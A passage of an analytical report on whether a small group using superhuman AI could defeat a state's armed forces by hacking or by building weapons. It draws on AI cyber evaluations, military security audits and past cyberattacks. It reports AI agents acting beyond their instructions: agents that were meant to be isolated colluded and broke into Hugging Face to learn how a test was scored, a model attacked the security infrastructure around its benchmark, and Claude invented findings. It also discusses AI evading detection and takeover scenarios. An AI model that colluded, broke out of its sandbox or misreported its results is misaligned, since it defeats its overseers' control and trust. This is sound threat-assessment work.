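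This is in tension with OpenAI's rating, which depends on success against hardened systems. "Hardened" probably covers a wide range of protection, and the browser and operating system that OpenAI chose may be easier to attack than Irregular's hardest targets. OpenAI withheld the product names because some systems may remain unpatched, so outsiders cannot check how difficult its targets were. OpenAI's two targets are also not "many". The rating seems defensible given everything else Astra found, but it is a judgement based on a range of evidence, not a pass-or-fail test result.

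Reaching OpenAI's Critical level also does not mean that an AI is superhuman at hacking. OpenAI's account of the two tests gives no times for human experts on the same targets, though the results do show that AI can do expert work for a day or two without help. The disasters that OpenAI plans for at this level are a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. These would be extremely serious, but none would give the attacker control of a country.

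In both of its tests, OpenAI gave Astra the *source code*, the human-readable version of a program. Attackers often have only the finished program and must work out what it does. OpenAI measured this ability with 262 versions of 19 privately written programs, which Astra could not have seen in training. Within four attempts, Astra fully solved 99.2 per cent of the versions and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7 per cent. Keeping source code secret may give less protection than it used to, though understanding a program is only a step towards breaking it.

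### Longer tasks and whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete by itself. Its measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time human experts need. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

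A model may use at most 2.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments it reads and writes, on each task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80 per cent of the time under this limit at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time for the period since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. At that rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about an hour and a half in a year. Leaving out any one model changes the estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit research group, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

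Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend. AISI cannot say by how much because its tasks are no longer hard enough. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. It is unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

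A long time horizon is not the same as superhuman skill. Human experts can do every task on which AISI timed them, so the measure shows how much of their work AI can take over, but it cannot show whether AI could do something that experts can't.

Real attacks also involve moving between machines, so AISI built two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks from beginning to end. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical machinery.

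AISI described its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial part. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent, assuming the attempts were independent.

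*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven earlier models on the same ranges, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used on an attempt added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau observed. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. This favours whoever can devote the most computing power to an attack, which gives people who run an AI company another advantage.

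Scores on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's separate test of long attacks, rose sharply over the summer. In June, Mythos Preview completed 29 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 completed 37 per cent, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Astra averaged 59 per cent in September and succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

Progress between versions of Mythos has been more gradual. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the new model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests.

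AISI's ranges leave out much of what makes a real network hard to attack. The models start with access to the network, which has no active defenders or defensive software, and they are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Tests on classified networks give more direct evidence about attacks on military networks.

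### Staying undetected

A coup by hacking would depend on surprise. If the attackers needed several days inside a network to prepare, the defenders would have that long to notice them and disconnect the network. A superhuman attacker would have to stay hidden from skilled people who were looking for it. There is much less evidence that AI can do this than that it can break into networks.

Irregular's set of 22 tasks tests evasion of detection as a separate skill. Astra was hardly better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding 52 per cent of the time compared with 51 per cent. Astra improved more on other skills, raising the success rate from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks. The set is small and only some of its tasks concern evasion, so the result may not hold more widely.

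Even a good chance of escaping notice shrinks quickly when an operation has many parts. If attackers had a 50% chance of staying hidden in each of ten networks, and the chances were independent, they would stay hidden in all ten about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). But the chances may not be independent. If the networks use the same detection software, a method that evades it in one network could work in the others. Attackers also would not need stealth if they could finish before anyone reacted.

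AISI says it is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would be a much better test of whether models can overcome active defenders. It has also tried several frontier models on a copy of its own cloud systems, including their defences and detection systems. AISI reports that all of the models found weaknesses worth patching. Because a security-minded organisation built the original systems for real use, this is stronger evidence than success on an undefended range. But it doesn't show that the models could take over a network while its defenders fight back.

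### Two operations outside the laboratory

A hacking team that uses AI can run many operations at once. Two real intrusions show how far this had gone by mid-2026.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points in each operation. The attackers broke into a few of the targets. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

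The AI in this campaign was useful because it did a great deal of routine work quickly, not because the work was superhuman in quality. The attackers also apparently had a state behind them, which makes them a poor match for the small group in the claim. It may matter more that Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its own service in September, investigated, and banned the accounts. An outsider who hacks with a company's AI risks being caught by the company, but the company's leaders might be able to switch the monitoring off.

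AI agents carried out the other intrusion without a human attacker. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit development, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

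Seven hundred agents worked on this one intrusion, more than a small group of people could match in number. The agents attacked a real company, so the objection that AISI's ranges have no defenders does not apply in the same way. But Hugging Face is a single technology company, and the break-in did not give anyone lasting control over it. OpenAI also wrote that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

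The intrusion also suggests a difficulty in using such agents for a coup. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and plotters would need hundreds of them to follow a plan and keep it secret. OpenAI later simulated the benchmark, with its cyber safeguards off, to see whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. Agents that stay within their instructions are safer for nearly everyone, but they would also be more dependable for a small group using them against the state.

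## From breaking into military networks to defeating armed forces

The third premise of the argument is that the group can turn its capability into military effect. For hackers, most of that work comes after the break-in, because access to a military's computers does not by itself change what its soldiers can do. The obvious target is *command and control*, the people, procedures and communications through which a military gives and carries out orders. The group could also attack weapons directly, or the systems that deliver fuel, spare parts and ammunition.

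### What lies between access and effect

Stuxnet, the best-documented cyberattack to do physical damage, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The attack shows that an attacker has to do much more than find flaws in software.

The plant's control systems had no internet connection, a precaution known as an *air gap*. Stuxnet crossed the gap on removable drives, and the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped get it inside. Militaries isolate many of their systems in the same way. However good an AI is at finding flaws, it can't physically carry a drive into a guarded site, so the group might have to recruit an insider.

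The isolation of military networks is often weaker than intended. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sponsors teams that try to physically enter secure facilities and access the networks from inside. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the teams carried out nine such missions that year and found weaknesses at multiple facilities that made cyber access possible. Attackers can also use radio links. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. Both methods require someone near the target, or at least a transmitter within range.

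An attacker also has to know how the target works. Stuxnet's makers had detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz, and David Sanger of the New York Times reported that they tested the program on centrifuges of the same type. Anyone can download Firefox and test attacks on it, but few people can obtain the software of an air-defence battery, and fewer still can watch how a crew uses it under pressure. AI has become good at understanding programs without their source code, but it still needs a copy of the program. Defence officials and contractors can get this software and knowledge much more easily than outsiders.

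After breaking into a network, an attacker still has to cause the intended effect. Stuxnet did so by changing the speed of centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, divide a cyberattack into seven stages and argue that AI tools could already carry out the first six with little or no human help. AI agents were weakest at the last stage, achieving the purpose of the break-in, because real networks are far messier than the contests in which AI had done well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 have since shown that AI can pursue an aim through a live network, but they were mostly after information, which an intruder only has to copy. To stop a brigade from moving, an attacker has to know which of its many systems the brigade cannot do without.

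Stuxnet also attacked only one plant. An army has thousands of sites and vehicles, and the first failures would warn everyone else to disconnect their equipment. The group therefore has to prepare its attacks in many places without being noticed and then set them off together.

Finally, the effect of an attack has to outlast repair. By outside estimates, Iran had to replace about 1,000 of Natanz's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and it went on enriching uranium. Organisations can also do without a network for a while. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had intermittent outages on its classified internal network on 17 November 2026 and closed its headquarters to most employees by the evening. A source quoted in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) insisted that classified national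 security work was continuing unimpeded. The director of national intelligence attributed the outages to maintenance, whereas a deliberate attacker would presumably have targeted whatever kept the essential work going.

How long an attack must keep an army disabled depends on the group's plan. Suppose an attack disables every unit, and the defenders restore a tenth of the units still down each hour (an invented rate). About 53 per cent would still be out of action after six hours (0.9⁶), and about 8 per cent after a day (0.9²⁴). Martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours, so a group that needed only one night might succeed. By the next evening, it would face a nearly restored army that knew what had happened. Recovery would be much slower if the attack ruined hardware.

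### How exposed military systems are

The best-known evidence is old and comes from cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). In one test, a two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. The developers of one system had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the testers used the unfixed flaws again to take control.

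The operators often failed to notice the intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it deliberately made its activity easy to spot. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system correctly detected the intruders, but nobody paid attention to its warning light because it was always red.

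These findings do not show that a remote attacker could have disabled the American arsenal in 2018. The developers still had time to repair the weapons before soldiers used them, and some programme officials complained that the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. GAO's sources replied that real adversaries can spend months or years on a target, while most tests last days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. At least one weapon kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but failed against insiders and people who could get physically close to it. That weakness matters if the group includes an official or an officer.

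Recent test results are somewhat better. DOT&E judges whether a system is *survivable*, which roughly means it can keep doing its job under attack, including cyberattack. In fiscal 2025 it found six of 12 systems survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, with the failures due mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. In the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) were found survivable. The improvement may be due to chance, since even if the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would pass about 12 per cent of the time.

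DOT&E also observed that its *red teams*, the testers who play the enemy, were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. But military users were moving many missions onto shared cloud systems, which concentrates the risk. In six long-running campaigns, red teams used access to networks at commands around the world to prepare attacks on other regions. An attacker who wanted to strike everywhere at once would look for this sort of connection.

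Commanders let testers cause only controlled, low-impact effects during exercises, because they want to finish the training, and some networks are off limits. So DOT&E learns a great deal about whether intruders can get in and how defenders respond, but much less about what an attack without these limits would do to a fighting force.

The Pentagon may also be doing less testing. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports GAO's finding that DOT&E had 173 programmes on its oversight list in May 2025 and removed 90 of them after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts. Some of the 90 had been cancelled or merged. DOT&E's annual report, however, lists 173 programmes at the end of September, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's account. In 2026 the Pentagon also took down the public links to DOT&E's reports, citing operational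 security, although POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still online in August.

In September 2026, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is responsible for defending the Pentagon's networks, told a conference in Washington that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*. He said the number of zero-days had risen tenfold. Defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but AI can now combine several minor-looking ones into a serious attack, so repairing only the worst flaws no longer keeps an organisation safe. Stanton had a reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for more maintenance, but his warning is more credible because he was also criticising the organisations he runs.

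Stanton will not allow AI agents on a live military network unless their operators understand what the agents are doing, because an agent that changed a setting might cut off an infantryman's radio during a fight. An attacker who wants to cut off the radio doesn't need to be so careful, and can therefore automate faster than the defenders. That advantage shrinks if the attacker hopes to use the same network to command the army afterwards.

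AI gives armed forces new weaknesses. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, compared it with the satellite navigation system GPS, which became a prime target because it gave American forces a great advantage. In *Remarks of Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), she warned that adversaries could corrupt the data used to train military AI or turn the model against its users. She was referring to foreign states, but the model's suppliers could do the same much more easily because their product is already inside the network.

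### The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

One statement suggests that much of this may already be out of date. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

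Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal test, in which red teams reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks. Some people on social media had taken him to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out the caveats.

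An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more modest account later that month. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The Next Web (2026) noted that this account rests on a single source and that nobody had claimed any real system was compromised from outside. The NSA declined to comment.

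The two versions differ a good deal. Finding a flaw is only the start of breaking in. Warner was also arguing for mandatory tests of AI models before release, so a dramatic example suited his purpose. But he named a senior general as his source, and the official did not say that Mythos had failed to exploit the flaws. The public doesn't know how many systems the testers tried, where they started from or whether anyone was defending the networks. Mythos probably made expert testers much faster at finding ways into secret networks.

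Even in Warner's version, the testers only gained access to "classified systems", which may include databases and email as well as anything that directs troops. Nobody has suggested that they tried to stop a unit from fighting. The government had also invited them, and probably gave them a starting point that outsiders would have had to obtain for themselves. But an official who controlled a red team would start from much the same position, so the episode is more worrying as evidence about insiders than about a gang with a stolen model.

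### What cyber operations have achieved in war

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers, including Ukraine's armed forces, to a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Western governments blamed Russia. The attack was extremely well timed, and the damage lasted, since Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

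Ukraine's army kept fighting despite the attack. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the military had relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup. The attack also spread beyond its target, and a manufacturer in Germany lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines. A superhuman attacker might have disabled the landlines and mobile networks too, but the invasion shows that such an attacker would have to bring down many different systems before an army lost the ability to coordinate.

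Hacking contributed more clearly to success in Venezuela, where American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency's cyber operations had made the raid possible by building a "flawless intelligence picture" (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). Special forces knew where Maduro was and seized him within four minutes of landing. Ellis was praising his own agency, but his claim is plausible because hackers are better at spying than at anything else.

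Military forces, rather than the hackers, captured Maduro. According to Radio Santa Fe's *Fuerza Espacial de EE.UU revela las armas utilizadas en Venezuela* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, more than 150 aircraft took part in the operation, and Space Force units created a "protective bubble" around it using *electromagnetic warfare*, which means interfering with an enemy's radio and radar signals. Maduro's vice-president then took over, and the Venezuelan armed forces remained in place. A small group with the same intelligence would know exactly where a president was sleeping, but would still need a force to seize him and a way to make the army accept the result.

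Radio Santa Fe reports that the Space Force also sent such equipment to support operations in Iran, where the United States and Israel went to war in 2026. Electronic attack accompanied air strikes there too. We cannot tell from either campaign what hackers could have achieved without conventional forces, and both operations had the resources of the world's strongest military behind them. However, the fact that no war has been won by hacking is only weak evidence against the claim about AI, because states with bombers have little reason to try to win without them.

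### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, offers a reason why cyber operations have often disappointed. Hacking, he argues, resembles older kinds of subversion, such as planting a spy or a saboteur, because the attacker secretly uses the victim's own systems against the victim. Its usefulness depends on how quickly the attacker can prepare and carry out an operation, how intense the effects are, and how well the attacker can control them. Improving one of these tends to worsen the other two.

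Attackers have to work in unfamiliar systems, and learning how those systems behave takes time. A rushed attack will probably have less effect, go wrong or be discovered early. Doing more damage requires deeper access to better-protected systems, which takes longer and gives the defenders more chances to notice. The attacker never has complete control, because the system's owner may change it or switch it off.

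Maschmeyer tested this on the five major disruptive cyber operations of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine before the full invasion. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. They kept control of the attack, but technicians went to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, was far more intense. It spread by itself to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and caused damage that the US government estimated at around $10 billion. Russia made no corresponding strategic gain.

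A coup by hacking would need a great deal of speed, intensity and control at once. The attacks would have to happen together before anyone could react, be strong enough to stop an army, and be precise enough to spare the communications, power and weapons that the new rulers want to use. If Maschmeyer's trade-off between the three holds for superhuman AI, the hacking path looks very difficult.

AI should help attackers most with speed. It can study thousands of systems at once and build exploits in hours, so an attacker could run many operations without taking less care over each. Some delays would remain however intelligent the AI was. A submarine's computers may be out of reach until it returns to port, and a unit's emergency procedures may not be observable until there is an emergency.

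AI's effect on control is less certain. An attacker with enough computing power could rehearse on simulated copies of the target, and an agent inside the network could adapt to unexpected events, whereas NotPetya could only keep spreading. But the attacker's knowledge of the real system would limit how accurate the simulations were. The agents might also act without orders, as agents did at Hugging Face, and discovery would end even a fast operation.

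Maschmeyer's trilemma can be thought of as a limit on how fast, strong and precise an operation can be at once. Better AI raises that limit, so an operation can be faster, stronger and more precise than any that people could run, though the attacker still has to give up some of one quality to get more of another. Whether that is enough to defeat an army depends on how much the attacker's AI raises the limit and how much the defenders' AI lowers it. Maschmeyer's evidence can't settle this because it comes from five operations by human hackers, all against one country.

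The five outcomes that count as overpowering a military also differ in how much control they require. A crude attack on communications can be enough to keep an army in its barracks for a night, but commanding the army's machines requires almost perfect control.

### Hacking an army of machines

In Forethought's main hacking scenario, the group seizes control of autonomous weapons. That would avoid several of these difficulties, because the captured machines would fight for the group.

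Dubber and Lazar see a limit to this because physical weapons need fuel, ammunition and maintenance. A machine that escapes its owners' control can do only so much before its supplies run out, and designers can add physical controls and human overrides. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. That reasoning is convincing for a long war. In a coup, a few thousand fully charged machines might take the capital before they needed resupply, and the group could then take over the depots.

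The harder question is how many weapons the group could seize at once, which depends on how much software they share. Suppose an army's autonomous weapons run on ten different *software families*, each developed separately and each controlling a tenth of the force. The group needs at least six of the ten to win. If it has the same chance *p* of breaking each family, and success with one makes no difference to its chances with the others, then its chance of winning is

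P(at least 6 of 10) = Σ C(10, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 10,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* families out of ten. If all the weapons shared one family, the chance of winning would simply be *p*.

| Chance of breaking one family | Chance of winning: one shared family | Chance of winning: ten families, six needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | about 5% |
| 50% | 50% | about 38% |
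| 60% | 60% | about 63% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99% |

Diversity protects an army well against a mediocre attacker. Using ten families instead of one reduces a 30 per cent chance of success to about 5 per cent. But ten families are slightly worse than one against an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of success, because a single family leaves a 10 per cent chance that the one attempt fails. The two arrangements are equally safe when *p* is about 58 per cent, so diversity helps only when *p* is lower than that, and it might be higher for an attacker with superhuman AI.

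The figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which real software rarely satisfies. Different weapons may use the same operating system, the same radio or the same code library, and one supplier may send updates to all of them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the group finds a flaw in some shared component that opens all ten families, and that otherwise it has its 30 per cent chance with each. Its overall chance of winning is then

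0.2 + 0.8 × 0.047 ≈ 0.24,

or about 24 per cent, five times as high as with ten truly independent families. This is the situation that Forethought fears if one AI project designs most of a military's machines. An army that buys from ten manufacturers may be much less diverse than it looks.

The independence assumption can also be wrong in a way that helps the defenders. If they discover the attack on one family, they may disconnect the others, making the group less likely to break into any of those. The calculation treats a family as either broken or safe, but a hacker might be able to switch weapons off without being able to command them. Nobody has published a realistic value of *p* for military weapons.

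For now, no country's army consists mainly of such machines. For decades, warships and missile batteries have been able to fire automatically at incoming missiles, without a person approving each shot, but they can't occupy government buildings. Some drones in Ukraine can complete an attack after losing contact with their operators, though people usually choose the target. Replicator, a Pentagon programme announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then. A person still selects or approves the targets of many machines that militaries call autonomous, so those machines fall outside the definition used here.

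American commanders want many more autonomous weapons. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare*. He also worried about the military's growing dependence on commercial software not designed for war. He was stating an intention and gave no numbers. But if the Pentagon buys autonomous weapons in quantity, its choices about shared software, separate suppliers and manual overrides will strongly affect whether a hacker could turn them against the state.

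## Superhuman weapons development, from design to a fielded force

A group that builds its own weapons does not have to wait for the state to automate its army, but it has to produce physical hardware. AI could be superhuman at weapons development by designing weapons that no human team could, or by designing ordinary ones much faster. Either way, a design cannot stop an army until someone has tested it, manufactured the weapon and supplied it to a force that can use it.

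### From concept to fielding

Weapons development usually has six stages. Planners first settle the *concept*, meaning what the weapon should do and whether it is feasible. Engineers turn the concept into a detailed *design*. In *testing*, they build prototypes and find the design's flaws. *Tooling* means setting up the machines and the production line, and *production* means making the weapon in quantity. *Fielding* puts the finished weapons into service with everything they need, including spare parts, fuel or electricity, and either trained operators or software to replace them.

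Concept work and design are nearly all thinking, so AI could speed them up enormously. It can speed up only part of testing. An AI can choose better experiments and interpret the results immediately, but a 1,000-hour engine test still takes six weeks. Tooling and production mostly need machines, materials and time. How long fielding takes depends on the weapon. Training a fighter pilot takes years, whereas a drone maker can copy a good autopilot onto every aircraft in an afternoon.

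The whole process is very slow in the United States. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon's major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO expects the figure to rise. The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to take five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies, and some reached the end without a weapon that soldiers could use. Mass production doesn't guarantee success either. The US Army has produced thousands of high-tech headsets for close combat, but GAO reported in June 2026 that three attempts over eight years had yet to deliver an operational capability.

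GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, reports that weapon programs still took 12 years on average, far longer than is physically necessary. GAO attributes much of the delay to overly prescriptive requirements and a habit of finishing each step before starting the next. A small group would not need committee approval and could move faster. The armed services planned reforms, but these only partly matched the practices of fast-moving companies. A military working at this pace would have to respond to a surprise with the weapons it already had.

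### How much a faster design saves

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, four for concept and design and six for everything else. AI then makes the first part 100 times faster. The new total is

4 ÷ 100 + 6 = 6.04 years.

The group has saved almost four years, but making the AI a million times faster would save only another two weeks. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took, a limit computer scientists call *Amdahl's law*.

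To finish within a year, the group must fit the other stages into the remaining 0.96 years, which means completing them at least 6 ÷ 0.96 = 6.25 times faster overall. A single slow stage could use up all of that time. The table shows one way to meet the target, using an invented division of the six years among the stages.

| Stage | Before AI | Only design faster | Every stage faster |
|---|---|---|---|
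| Concept and design | 4 years | 0.04 years | 0.04 years (100 times faster) |
| Testing | 3 years | 3 years | 0.30 years (10 times) |
| Tooling | 1 year | 1 year | 0.33 years (3 times) |
| Production | 1 year | 1 year | 0.20 years (5 times) |
| Fielding | 1 year | 1 year | 0.10 years (10 times) |
| Total | 10 years | 6.04 years | 0.97 years |

The last column barely meets the target, and only if the group finishes tooling in four months. If tooling took six months, the total would be nearly 14 months.

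Real stages overlap and affect one another. Much of the time in testing goes to failures that send engineers back to the design. If testing normally takes six rounds of six months each, a better design that passes after two rounds cuts it from three years to one, although no individual test runs any faster. The simple calculation leaves out this saving. A group could also skip several stages by writing new software for existing hardware, since an ordinary drone needs no new factory. But the state can buy the same drones, so the group's advantage would lie entirely in the software.

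### Simulation, robots and automated factories

Forethought expects AI to speed up the physical stages too, because the AI it envisions can control robots that do manual work. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in 2025 and could cost less than $1 once companies mass-produce them. Such robots could build prototypes, run experiments day and night, and staff the factories. Forethought also thinks an AI could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, so a test that failed in the morning might lead to a new design by lunchtime.

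Simulation could replace some physical tests, but it is most trustworthy where earlier tests have shown that it matches reality. The United States has maintained its nuclear arsenal without explosive tests since 1992, but its simulations draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and a new kind of weapon has no such record. Established weapons makers have been slow to use simulation. GAO found that few programmes test a complete digital prototype under simulated conditions of use, so a builder who does may make easy gains.

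Building factories is harder to speed up. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months in China at the fastest, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Any of these would take up at least half of the year in the example above. Past emergencies suggest that money and urgency speed up industrial growth only to a limited extent. During the Second World War, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing, despite enormous government spending.

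Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage and staff the work. They mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which they expect to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production. Their figures show how slowly a group would have to start, but given these assumptions, they don't refute Forethought.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a Forethought podcast interview conducted by Moorhouse (2026), the physicist Damon Binder estimated that an economy in which machines did all the labour could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions. Even at that rate, a company with a thousandth of a country's industrial capacity would need about ten years to match it (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The company could outgrow the economy for a while by buying what others make, but its suppliers would see the orders. Someone who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism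 Forum thought Binder had shown that such growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

A group with good enough weapons might not need anything like a country's industry to build them. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson imagined a leader who sets up some automated factories within a military research project and quickly makes "nanobots or just amazing drones". He said this depended on accepting the more science-fiction-like claims about superintelligence.

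A familiar weapon needs little testing, but the group would have to make a great many of them because the army has similar ones. A revolutionary weapon might win in small numbers, but it would need the most testing because nobody has built anything like it. Forethought's path is most convincing if AI can predict how an unprecedented weapon will behave before anyone builds it, and there is no good evidence yet that it can.

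### What AI contributes today

AI's skill at calculation is no longer in much doubt. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The experts at first thought it had made several more mistakes, but then found that the errors were in their own solutions.

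Most of these problems have no obvious connection with weapons. One of the closer ones requires simulating disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which is related to work that aircraft designers do. The results suggest that many of the calculations in a design stage could soon cost almost nothing. An open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 27 of the problems, so outsiders have some of this ability too.

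Chandra and colleagues don't regard their test as a measure of autonomous research. They chose problems that experts could solve by adapting known techniques. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a more promising question when the first one proves too hard, and still need people to set the direction. A weapons designer has to make that sort of choice constantly. The designer also has to deal with parts that don't fit and materials that behave unexpectedly, which the test didn't cover because none of its 50 problems involved hardware.

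The best public example from defence engineering is a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In August 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights, though the simulation gave the AI perfect information about its opponent. AI first flew a modified F-16 in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew a practice dogfight against a crewed fighter, with safety pilots on board. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights. Even with an existing aircraft and a win in simulation, it took three years to attempt a dogfight in the air. Some of the delay was due to caution about people's lives, and plotters with cheap, uncrewed drones would have less need for that caution. Because people had designed the aircraft, the project is evidence about autonomy in fielded weapons but provides little evidence about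 AI's ability to invent new ones.

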